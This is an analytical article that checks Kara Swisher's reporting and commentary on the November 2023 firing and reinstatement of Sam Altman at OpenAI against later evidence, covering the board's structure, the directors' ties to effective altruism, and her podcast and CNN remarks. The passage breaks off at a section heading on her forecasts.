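# Kara Swisher's coverage of the OpenAI board crisis

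## The firing of Sam Altman and Swisher's position as a reporter

Kara Swisher is an American journalist who has covered the business of the internet since 1994. In November 2023 she became one of the most closely followed reporters on a crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November and agreed late the following Tuesday to take him back. In between, the directors explained almost nothing in public. On X (formerly Twitter), Swisher posted what her sources told her. She also discussed the crisis on her podcasts and on CNN, and wrote about it in her memoir *Burn Book* (2024).

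Swisher's coverage mixed reports of who did what with opinions about who had behaved well. These need to be checked separately, because a reporter can get the events right and still misjudge the people involved. Both checks require some knowledge of how OpenAI worked in 2023, since the firing makes little sense if OpenAI is treated as an ordinary company.

### How a charity came to control the company

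OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders had considered other forms, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article from the Monday of the crisis. They saw no realistic way to start a government project, and they did not want a single for-profit company to own the superintelligence they hoped to build. So they set up a charity and tried to raise $1 billion. Within four years they had learned that even a billion dollars would cover little of the cost of training large AI models.

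In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced its solution, a hybrid "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP that could take investors' money and give employees something like equity. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

The cap mattered less in 2023 than the rules on control. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to OpenAI's Charter, the document that sets out its mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that this duty came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and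 can remove them, but OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, the largest, could do neither.

When OpenAI drew up this arrangement, it employed around 100 people. By late 2023 it had more than 700, and Microsoft had committed $13 billion. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) put the company's valuation in a planned share offering at nearly $90 billion. It called this an initial public offering, which seems to be a mistake. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* describes a private sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which the firing derailed. Many of the staff therefore stood to gain or lose a good deal of money depending on what the board did next.

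### The six directors

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no equity in the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, which he had co-founded. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

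Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so the firing needed all four votes.

A year earlier, four votes would not have been enough, because the board had nine members. Three left during 2023, and nobody replaced them. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left early in the year. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates the departure of Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, to March and that of Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, to July. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, by the software developer Simon Willison, links to a *New York Times* article and highlights its explanation that the seats stayed empty because the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly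 over who should fill them.

OpenAI has since changed its legal form, but a nonprofit still controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Altman is back on the board, and D'Angelo is the only one of the four directors who voted against him to remain on it.

### From 17 to 22 November

- Friday 17 November. Around noon in California, the four directors dismissed Altman on a video call. Sutskever had convened it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*. Minutes later they removed Brockman from the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and announced that Brockman would stay on as an employee. He quit within hours. That evening SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) carried news of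 three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.
- Saturday 18 November. Investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back, and talks began.
- Sunday 19 November. Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch.
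- Monday 20 November. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. By mid-afternoon more than 95 percent had signed, as Platformer reported, and the count ended at 745 of about 770. Sutskever was among them. He had written on X that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.
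- Tuesday 21 November. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. It came late in the evening in California, so many accounts date it to the 22nd. TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023) lists the new directors as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and the deal included an investigation into the firing.

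### One sentence of explanation

In its announcement on the Friday, OpenAI (2023) gave a single reason for firing Altman. A review by the board had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job, and they no longer had confidence in him. The announcement contained no example of what he had concealed or misstated, and no indication of the subject. The Associated Press (2023) asked a company spokesperson what the lack of candour was about and got no immediate reply.

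OpenAI's leaders gave several explanations for the firing. At a staff meeting afterward, Sutskever said it had been necessary to ensure that OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) for the benefit of all humanity. Some employees took him to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. On Sunday night Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The same night, the four directors told employees in a memo that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no example.

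These statements are easier to reconcile than they seemed at the time. Directors who believe that a chief executive keeps things from them may want him out, and sincerely think the mission is at stake, without disputing any particular safety decision. But an outsider in November 2023 could not tell whether this was what had happened, and "a breakdown in communication" sounded like a poor reason to upend a company of that size. Platformer judged that the statements together all but exonerated Altman, and that the board's silence had let him become the hero of the story.

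The four directors who had voted to fire Altman were not telling reporters why; Toner declined to comment when Platformer emailed her. Reporters had to rely on employees, executives, investors and friends of the principals, many of whom would speak only anonymously and most of whom wanted a particular outcome. Once about 97 percent of the staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return, a journalist calling people at OpenAI was very likely to reach someone who supported him. Anonymous sources can be accurate, and they are often the only ones available on questions like who is about to resign. They are much weaker evidence about other people's motives, because readers who don't know who is speaking cannot correct for the speaker's interest.

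The theories about why Altman was fired varied in quality. On 30 November, CJR was still considering two of them. The first, which Reuters had reported from unnamed sources, was that a research advance called Q* had alarmed people at OpenAI, though other sources soon played this down. The second involved a quarrel between Altman and Toner over an academic paper she had co-written, which he thought was too hard on OpenAI and too kind to its competitor Anthropic. On 22 November, when the crisis was already over, Willison linked to the *Times* article on the board's feuds and described it as the first reporting he had seen with even "a glimmer of an explanation".

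### Effective altruism and the board

One theory about the firing involved effective altruism (EA), and it needed no anonymous source because part of it was on the public record. EA is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good they can, and then do it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* gives a similar definition. Much of the movement's money and effort goes to causes such as global health, but part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks, including the risk that advanced AI escapes human control. EA organisations were funding research on that risk well before ChatGPT existed. The movement's reputation had collapsed in late 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's best-known donor and had defrauded his customers.

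So when a board with EA members fired a popular chief executive, people drew the connection at once. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, speculating about an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is a dismissive label for someone who wants AI development slowed.)

Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism are well documented. Toner had advised on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to the movement, as OpenAI (2021) mentioned when it appointed her. McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, part of the charity group that houses the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours. The group named her as a trustee in its 2023 recruitment notice, *Apply or nominate someone to join the boards of Effective Ventures*. A later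 notice, *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, dates her service from 2021 to early 2024, so she was a trustee when she voted to fire Altman.

Accounts differ on how close D'Angelo was to effective altruism. The news site Semafor counted him with Toner and McCauley as having "deep ties" to the movement, but Obsolete found the evidence thin. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Semafor also claimed, without linking to a source, that he had echoed the movement's concerns about AI. None of the long-standing effective altruists whom Obsolete asked considered him one of them. His name had never appeared on the movement's main online forum, while Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Forum mentions are a crude measure, but their complete absence is hard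 to reconcile with deep ties. D'Angelo had signed a 2023 public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but Altman had signed it too, so it doesn't distinguish the two sides.

Semafor described Sutskever as broadly sympathetic to EA views on AI. Obsolete objected that this standard would also include Alan Turing, who worried about machines that outthink people. Roberts did not settle where Sutskever stood and counted "at least two" directors with EA ties, which is about as much as the evidence supports. OpenAI had earlier denied that any of its directors were effective altruists, which was misleading at best given Toner's and McCauley's histories.

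The movement had also joined the board openly. The forum post *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?* recounts that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that its head, Holden Karnofsky, held a board seat until 2021. When Toner took over that seat, Altman said he was "delighted" to have her and praised her emphasis on safety. The two directors tied to the movement needed the votes of Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and D'Angelo, the head of a technology company, to fire Altman, so any account that rests on effective altruism alone leaves half the votes unexplained.

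### Swisher's career and her acquaintance with Altman

Swisher came to this story with three decades of sources in the technology business. She covered the early commercial internet for the *Washington Post*, wrote a book on the online service AOL, and joined the *Wall Street Journal* in 1997, where her column, "Boom Town", dealt with the companies and personalities of Silicon Valley. With her colleague Walt Mossberg she started the All Things Digital conference in 2003, and the two built a reputation for interviewing chief executives live on stage. In 2014 they founded the technology news site Recode and the Code Conference. (Toner spoke at that conference less than two months before the firing. Platformer's writer asked her there whether she would really use the board's power to stop OpenAI's work, and she did not give a direct answer.)

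From 2018 to 2022 Swisher wrote opinion columns for the *New York Times*. By the time of the crisis she held a post at *New York Magazine* and hosted two podcasts. On *Pivot*, she and the business professor Scott Galloway comment on the news, and both give their opinions openly. *On with Kara Swisher*, which began in 2022, consists mainly of long interviews. She also appeared on CNN as a commentator. She was used to reporting quickly on corporate upheaval, and in 2011 had won a Gerald Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism, for live-blogging Yahoo's earnings calls.

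Swisher had known Altman for many years and had interviewed him several times, and she told her audience on air that she likes him. The disclosure counts in her favour. Because Altman's circle knew and trusted her, she was well placed to hear quickly what it was doing, and her reports on its plans deserve weight. She had no special insight into the four directors' thinking, though, and her closeness to Altman gave her a reason, which she admitted, to think well of the man they had fired. Her audience often got the news from her on X and her verdict on a podcast within a day, based partly on the same sources.

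## What Swisher reported between 17 and 21 November 2023, and which reports held up

Swisher began posting about Altman's dismissal on the day it happened, and she was still posting on Tuesday afternoon, hours before OpenAI announced his return. Her posts on X were quick and chatty (she called her material "scoopage"). One post might combine a fact from a source, a guess about what would happen next and a jab at the people involved. Readers could soon check both the facts and the guesses, but a wrong fact counts against a reporter more than a wrong guess.

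### Friday: departures, a "misalignment" and Sutskever

Robison's *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023), published in Fortune on Friday, reported that Swisher had written that day that "more major departures" from OpenAI were imminent. Swisher gave no names. Brockman resigned within hours of the firing. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that three senior researchers had told associates they were leaving too: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had worked at OpenAI for seven years.

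How much credit Swisher deserves depends partly on whether she posted before Brockman resigned. Fortune's story has a timestamp of 3:40 p.m. Eastern time, but it also covers his resignation, which came later, so Fortune must have updated it, and the timestamp doesn't show which came first. If Swisher posted first, she had word that OpenAI was about to lose its president. The researchers' resignations that evening made her right even if she posted after he resigned.

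Robison also quoted Swisher's first explanation of the firing, a "'misalignment' of the profit versus nonprofit adherents" at the company, which Swisher qualified with "as I understand it". She meant a split among people, not the usual sense in AI research of a system whose goals differ from its designers'. Later that night she wrote, citing sources, that Altman's pursuit of profit and the speed of development had put his side at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. One person on Altman's side called the firing a "coup", she wrote, while another thought it was the right move. The second remark is one of the few signs in her posts that she was hearing from anyone who approved of the firing.

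Another post was about DevDay, OpenAI's first developer conference, on 6 November, where Altman announced tools for building custom chatbots and a store for distributing them. Swisher called the way he introduced the store an "inflection moment of Altman pushing too far, too fast".

Few other explanations were available that night. Semafor reported that Altman had been raising a separate venture fund, but could not say whether this was related to the firing. The newsletter writer Eric Newcomer wrote that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning. Swisher's account was simpler and fitted what the public already knew about a charity controlling a business, and it spread quickly. On Saturday the technology blogger John Gruber quoted her posts at length and concluded that OpenAI had a "deep philosophical fissure". The technology site Ars Technica used the DevDay post. Slashdot's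 *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* repeated the post from Ars Technica and added Swisher's joke that the firing was a "badly managed coup de Sam".

The Week's *Inside Sam Altman's 'extraordinary firing' from OpenAI* called Swisher's theory "the most popular theory". Its summary had Sutskever "assembling" the rest of the board, which a reader could take to mean that he had picked the directors, but Swisher had claimed only that he won them over. Fortune (2024) was still citing her in August 2024 for the division of OpenAI into one camp around Altman and Brockman and another around Sutskever and Toner. This repetition did little to confirm the theory, since these outlets got it from her. The evidence that came out after the crisis is a better test.

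The blog roundup *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) quotes Swisher's post on Sutskever. Sources had told her that he was "at the center of this" after growing tension with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence", and that "he got the board on his side". The claim that he was at the center held up. In Brockman's timeline, Sutskever had the leading part in the firing, and Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting that afternoon. When employees asked him whether it was a coup, he said he understood why they chose the word but disagreed with it.

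The claim that Sutskever had won over the other directors is shakier. After he changed sides on Monday, VentureBeat suggested that he might have gone along with a majority and done the talking because he was an executive at the company. Nobody outside the board could say in November 2023 who had persuaded whom. Swisher also posted two different explanations on the same night, a rivalry over role and influence and a dispute over profit and safety, without saying which mattered more. Both may be true, but the outlets that picked up her theory mostly repeated the one about profit and safety.

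### "Manipulative and headstrong"

Swisher also wrote that the directors who voted against Altman felt he was "manipulative and headstrong" and wanted to do as he pleased. She commented, "That sounds like a typical SV [Silicon Valley] CEO to me", though she allowed that OpenAI might not be a typical Silicon Valley company. She wrote that the directors had "a lot of explaining to do".

Swisher didn't say who had described the directors' feelings to her. Newcomer's sources told him over the weekend that some directors found Altman dishonest and unreliable, and believed they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what he told them. This account was related to Swisher's but more serious, because a board can hardly do its job if it can't trust the chief executive's word. Swisher's wording made Altman sound closer to headstrong, which is only a nuisance to a board, and her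 joke made the complaint seem even smaller.

Six months later, in the Disconnect article *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart*, the technology critic Paris Marx cited this post as evidence that Swisher had been spreading Altman's version of events. Marx quoted the line about a typical chief executive but left out her qualification, which makes the post look more dismissive than it was. He objected more broadly to her emphasis and advocacy, but did not dispute her reports of who resigned, who signed the letter or when Microsoft found out. Those reports could be accurate even if she gave too little weight to the most important complaint.

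On 22 November, after OpenAI had reinstated Altman, Swisher wrote that he was no different from most talented people: "aggressive, sometimes imperious and yes, self-serving".

### Microsoft's surprise, and the weekend

Swisher correctly reported that Microsoft had learned of the firing only minutes before the public did. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had one minute's warning and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those surprised. OpenAI's employees complained in their letter on Monday that the firing had surprised Microsoft.

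Other reporters led the coverage of the weekend's negotiations. In its running timeline, Fortune (2023) credited The Verge with Saturday's news that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman. It credited Bloomberg with reporting that Murati and other executives were demanding the board's resignation, and The Information with a memo in which chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return. VentureBeat credited The Information with the news of Shear's appointment on Sunday night.

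Some of this reporting was premature. The Verge's source, who was close to Altman, said the board had since wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline by which many employees were set to resign. The next day the board hired Shear instead.

After Altman wrote on X that the board should pursue him for the full value of his shares if he started "going off", Swisher suspected that he was trolling the company. "He has almost no shares, I believe," she wrote on Saturday. She was nearly right, as the columnist Dave Lee noted a few days later that Altman held no stock in OpenAI.

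Swisher's main prediction from Friday night, that Altman "will have a new company up by Monday", was wrong. Instead, just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced the research unit at Microsoft. Her prediction had some basis, as the technology analysts Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball wrote that Altman and Brockman had considered founding a startup, which would probably have set them back by more than a year. The Microsoft unit could generously be counted as a new company, since OpenAI's employees called it a "subsidiary" run by the two men. But Nadella admitted on television on Monday that neither man had formally signed on, and by Tuesday night Altman was on his way back to OpenAI.

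### Monday: the employee letter

Swisher's clearest scoop was the letter from OpenAI's staff. "Breaking: 505 of 700 employees @OpenAI tell the board to resign," she posted early on Monday 20 November, with a copy attached. According to VentureBeat, the news broke before 6 a.m. in California. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* credits her with posting the letter online first. Wired also reported the letter, and Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) credits both Wired and Swisher with the initial count of about 500 signatories.

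The employees wrote in their letter that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that Microsoft had assured the whole staff of jobs. They wanted Altman and Brockman to return and two new lead independent directors to be appointed, suggesting Taylor and Hurd. They also alleged that the directors had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The *Wall Street Journal* later attributed almost the same words to Toner, so this part of the letter seems to have been accurate too.

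Swisher had the signatures right but the size of the staff slightly wrong. Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) gave "700-plus" employees, while CBS News and Engadget gave about 770. The higher figure lowers the share who had signed from 72 percent to 66, still a large majority. The signature count was out of date within hours. Bloomberg put it above 700 by Monday afternoon, and the Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, which carried a *Financial Times* report, gave 747 of 770 by the end of the day. Other accounts gave 745. On Tuesday Swisher herself wrote of "770 committed employees".

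This report was stronger than anything she posted on Friday because readers could read the letter's demands and check whether Murati and Sutskever had signed, instead of trusting an unnamed source's account of the mood at OpenAI. Details still changed in the retelling. VentureBeat wrote that twelve senior employees had signed the letter and were threatening to resign, with the support of the other staff. In the text that Engadget quoted, the threat comes from "we, the undersigned", which means everyone who signed.

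### Tuesday: Toner and the talks

Swisher next posted that sources had told her the "key tension" was between Altman and Helen Toner, who "might have been pressed" to leave the board before the firing. Crikey, an Australian news site, quoted the post in a profile of Toner and dated it to Tuesday, which in Australia began early on Monday morning in California. The profile doesn't mention the research paper at the centre of the quarrel, which the *New York Times* reported on 21 November, so Swisher probably posted slightly before the *Times* report.

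The *Times* then reported details that Swisher's post lacked. Altman had reprimanded Toner over the paper and tried to remove her from the board in the weeks before his own dismissal, according to *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, The Daily Beast's summary of the *Times* report. The *Times* had obtained an email documenting the reprimand. In December, a person familiar with the events told the *New Yorker* that Altman had played directors off against each other to force Toner out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays that account and describes the paper. Toner and her co-authors criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that its release may have triggered, and praised Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude.

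Swisher was right that Toner had come under pressure to leave, but she didn't say who had applied the pressure or why. Without those details, "Toner might have been pressed to leave" could describe a troublesome director with a grudge. A chief executive trying to remove a director who had criticised his company might worry the other directors as well. It is harder to say whether this was the *key* tension, because Swisher's sources had put Sutskever at the centre on Friday, and the firing needed four votes.

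Her last major report before the settlement was a thread that began at 1:08 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November. Swisher (2023) wrote that "many sources" had told her the two sides were having "fruitful negotiations". Altman had help from well-known friends in technology, including Taylor and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb. D'Angelo and Shear represented the board. Sutskever was not taking part because he had signed a letter demanding his own removal. The smaller investors were not taking part either, and Microsoft was following the talks.

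This report was new and correct. The evening before, the *Financial Times* had described the board as ready to find out whether employees would really quit. By Tuesday night OpenAI had announced a deal under which Taylor, whom Swisher had listed among Altman's helpers that afternoon, would chair the new board. She also wrote that she had many more details but was still getting multiple sources to confirm them. In the same thread she complained that the board had been "a cipher and a little too doomsday focused".

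One fact in the thread was wrong. Swisher wrote that Microsoft had a "49 percent stake" in OpenAI, a figure that many outlets used at the time. Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of the company and was entitled only to a share of its profits. Swisher expected the stake to bring Microsoft board seats, "maybe two", but OpenAI's investors could not choose directors, and Microsoft got only a non-voting observer.

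She did better with the forecast she labelled "my take". She wrote that Altman would return as chief executive with a new, larger board that would keep perhaps one of the current directors. Altman did return, and D'Angelo stayed on the board. Fortune (2023) noted that the announcement followed widespread speculation, so the prediction was no longer bold by Tuesday afternoon, although many people had wrongly expected the same outcome on Saturday. The new board was at first smaller than the old one, with three members, and did not exceed six until March 2024. Swisher also thought OpenAI would remain a nonprofit with a profit-making arm, which still broadly describes it after its 2025 restructuring.

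### Reports and predictions compared with events

Two of the reports below are explanations of the directors' motives, which nobody outside the board could confirm at the time.

| Day | What Swisher posted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | | | |
| Friday | More major departures were imminent | Three senior researchers resigned that evening; Brockman quit too, perhaps before her post | Right |
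| Friday | A profit–nonprofit "misalignment", with DevDay an issue | The board gave no details | Unconfirmed at the time |
| Friday | Sutskever was at the centre and won over the board | He led the firing and defended it to staff | Right on his role; the rest was unclear |
| Friday | Directors found Altman "manipulative and headstrong" | The board gave no details | Unconfirmed at the time |
| Friday | Microsoft learned minutes beforehand | One minute, according to Fortune | Right |
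| Saturday | Altman had almost no shares | He held no stock in OpenAI | Close |
| Monday | 505 of 700 employees had signed the letter | The staff numbered about 770; 747 had signed by night, according to The Irish Times | Right on signatures; staff total too low |
| Monday or Tuesday | The key tension was with Toner, who may have been pressed to leave | Altman had tried to remove her | Right on the pressure; "key" unproven |
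| Tuesday | The talks were fruitful | OpenAI announced a deal that night | Right |
| Tuesday | Microsoft had a 49 percent stake | It had a right to a share of profits | Wrong |
| **Predictions** | | | |
| Friday | Altman would have a new company by Monday | Microsoft announced a unit for him; he went back to OpenAI | Wrong |
| Tuesday | Altman would return and one director might stay | He returned and D'Angelo stayed | Right |
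| Tuesday | The new board would be larger | It began with three members | Wrong at first |
| Tuesday | Microsoft would probably get board seats | It got a non-voting observer | Wrong |
| Tuesday | OpenAI would stay a nonprofit with a profit arm | A nonprofit still controls the business | Right so far |

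## How she judged the board, Altman and effective altruism on air and in "Burn Book"

Swisher argued for her opinions more fully on air than on X, where they came in asides. In an emergency episode of *Pivot* about Altman's firing, she called the directors inexperienced and said they had handled their public statement badly. Her co-host, Galloway, argued that a board would not fire Altman without a serious reason.

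His argument relies on how boards normally behave. Firing a successful chief executive without warning can ruin a company and embarrass its directors, so when directors do it anyway, outsiders have some reason to think they know something damaging. This is less convincing for OpenAI, because its independent directors held no equity and no shareholder could remove them. But Sutskever, who voted with them, had a great deal to lose.

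Swisher judged the directors by how they fired Altman. They surprised their largest investor and published one vague sentence of explanation. This was good evidence that they were inexperienced, but weaker evidence that they had no good reason, since inexperienced people can also mishandle a justified decision. Galloway seems to have been closer to the truth about their reason. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, two later books say that the board and Altman's top lieutenants lost trust in him because he told them conflicting stories.

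### The interview with Nadella

On Monday 20 November, Swisher interviewed Nadella for a joint episode of her two podcasts. He had announced the night before that Altman would join Microsoft. Nadella said that the board had not consulted him about the firing. In an excerpt republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, he promised that Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this". He was vaguer about how he would prevent it, and in a Bloomberg interview the same day he left open whether Microsoft would ask for seats on the board (Fortune, 2023).

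Swisher's own opinion was that the board would go. She was right about all of them except D'Angelo.

Nadella was not a neutral source. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?* cites a person familiar with his thinking, who said the ideal outcome for Microsoft was Altman's return to OpenAI. Nadella strengthened Altman's position by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. Swisher's listeners heard about the board's failings from a man who was putting pressure on it, and the directors gave no interviews to answer him.

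### On CNN

Swisher went further on CNN, where she called the directors "incompetent" while Altman was still out and argued that they should resign so that he could return, according to Disconnect. She was now recommending the outcome her sources on Altman's side wanted, while still reporting on the talks that might produce it. She also blamed the dispute on pettiness and egos, and dismissed the investigation that came with Altman's return as a "fig leaf". OpenAI later published only a summary of its findings, so her suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out.

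In a CNN conversation with Chris Wallace, Swisher rejected the idea of a conflict between people who wanted to go faster and people who wanted more safeguards, calling the choice between speed and safety "a false dichotomy". She said that Altman, compared with many people in technology, was "talking about the problems".

This is hard to reconcile with her posts on the first night, when she reported that Altman's pursuit of profit and the speed of development had set his side against a more cautious one. Slashdot took her to be denying that this conflict had caused the firing, and contrasted her view with NPR's account of "two competing tribes" inside OpenAI. Her quoted words support a narrower claim, that Altman was not one of the people who ignore the risks. If that is what she meant, she could have been consistent in reporting that the directors believed Altman was sacrificing caution to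 profit while thinking they were wrong about him. Her post about DevDay, which said Altman was pushing "too far, too fast", fits only if she was relaying her sources' view rather than her own.

Even the narrower claim needed a better argument. Altman had talked about the dangers of AI, including to Congress, but a chief executive can do that and still release products faster than his directors think wise. The dispute Swisher had reported on Friday was about the pace of his business.

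She did not entirely take Microsoft's side. When Wallace asked whether he should worry more about AI now, she told him to worry about big companies, including Microsoft, taking over the field. She also thought AI could turn out well or "kill you".

### What she told Preet Bharara

About a week after the settlement, Swisher gave a fuller account to Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor, on *Stay Tuned with Preet*, a podcast from CAFE. Bharara asked her what the board had meant when it said Altman had not been candid. "I have no idea," she said, and added that nobody outside knew. Platformer had also found the reason for the firing no clearer on Monday than on Friday.

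Swisher then said that Altman had been trying to get Toner off the board, and that she suspected he "might've been sneaky" about it. She treated this as ordinary boardroom behaviour. But a chief executive who is sneaky about removing one of the people who supervise him is not being candid with his board, so Swisher had described a possible example of what she said she could not explain.

She treated other possible complaints the same way, such as that the directors might have disliked Altman's investments or his trips to the Gulf states to raise money for a hardware device or for chips. "He was doing his job," she said. That is a fair defence of his fundraising, but it does not address what he told the directors about it. Their statement had accused him of a lack of candour and had not objected to any particular project.

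Swisher was harder on Toner. She argued that a director who insults the company in print should leave the board. Most people would probably agree if this were an ordinary company, but OpenAI's directors ran a charity whose mission came before the interests of its business. A director could reasonably think that comparing AI companies' safety practices was part of that mission. There is still a case for raising such criticism with the board first, but Swisher stated her rule as if OpenAI's structure made no difference.

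She then said that Toner "was very much through this other company called Anthropic", which former OpenAI employees had founded and which took a different view of safety. The phrase is garbled, but a listener could easily conclude that Toner represented a competitor, when in fact she worked at Georgetown. If Swisher meant only that Toner sympathised with Anthropic's approach, the paper supports her, since Toner and her co-authors had praised the company for holding back its chatbot. The Information had also reported during the crisis that OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger, which may have led Swisher to associate Toner with the company more strongly.

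Swisher's complaint that the worried directors "weren't technical" has better support. She admitted that she wasn't technical either, and said she relied on people she trusted, most of whom placed themselves between the optimists and the pessimists. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Toner and McCauley were frustrated at lacking the technical depth to evaluate the risks. If anything, this makes the candour charge more serious, because directors who cannot judge a system for themselves depend on the chief executive to tell them the truth about it.

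Swisher's description of a board's duties also weakened her argument. She said the board's job is to hire and fire the chief executive, not to run the company, and these directors had fired the chief executive. She partly conceded this when she said that the firing had felt like a coup but could not really be one "because they're the board".

Her criticism of how the directors removed Altman was better supported. They gave Microsoft about a minute's notice and offered no specifics when senior executives asked for them. Swisher thought OpenAI "would've been killed" if Altman had stayed out, because the staff would have left and Microsoft could have escaped its contract. Nobody can test that, but it was a reasonable fear, since nearly the whole staff was threatening to resign.

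Swisher's model of a good board was Google's. She recalled that investors had wanted to get rid of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and that the board brought in an experienced manager, Eric Schmidt, to run the company with them. Fortune (2023) reported that technology watchers had been comparing Altman to Steve Jobs, whom Apple pushed out in 1985, since the first night of the crisis. When Bharara raised the comparison, Swisher doubted that Altman had earned it yet.

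### Effective altruists and "P(doom) people"

On the emergency *Pivot* episode, Swisher passed on a text from an anonymous source who called the four directors effective altruists, then said she was unsure the label fitted. Her doubt was justified, because only Toner and McCauley had well-documented ties to the movement. But listeners could not tell whether the source had a stake in the dispute.

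Others were much less careful. Vinod Khosla wrote in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* of the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and blamed its misapplication. As OpenAI's first venture investor, Khosla had money at risk. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* drew on one of Swisher's threads to make its own case against people who fear disaster from AI.

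Swisher talked with Bharara about "P(doom) people". P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and she remembered guests at a Silicon Valley dinner party comparing their figures a decade earlier. She thought science fiction and gaming had made such people too ready to expect the worst. She said that the departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had upset the balance of the board, and that the P(doom) people "had gained control".

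She was right that the departures mattered. But when she went through the directors one by one, her own account did not give the P(doom) people control:

- Toner and McCauley, she said, "certainly had a point of view" on the dangers.
- Sutskever had become worried and sided with them. She also thought he was unhappy because OpenAI had demoted him a little, yet suspected that he was the only one with pure motives.
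- She was "not so sure" about D'Angelo. He had an AI business of his own, and she wondered about self-interest.

The firing needed D'Angelo's vote, and by Swisher's own account he may have cast it for reasons unrelated to fear of an AI catastrophe. She also described Sutskever's motives as mixed. That fear may well have influenced some of the directors, but Swisher had not shown that it explained why a majority voted to fire Altman.

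### Her forecasts on air

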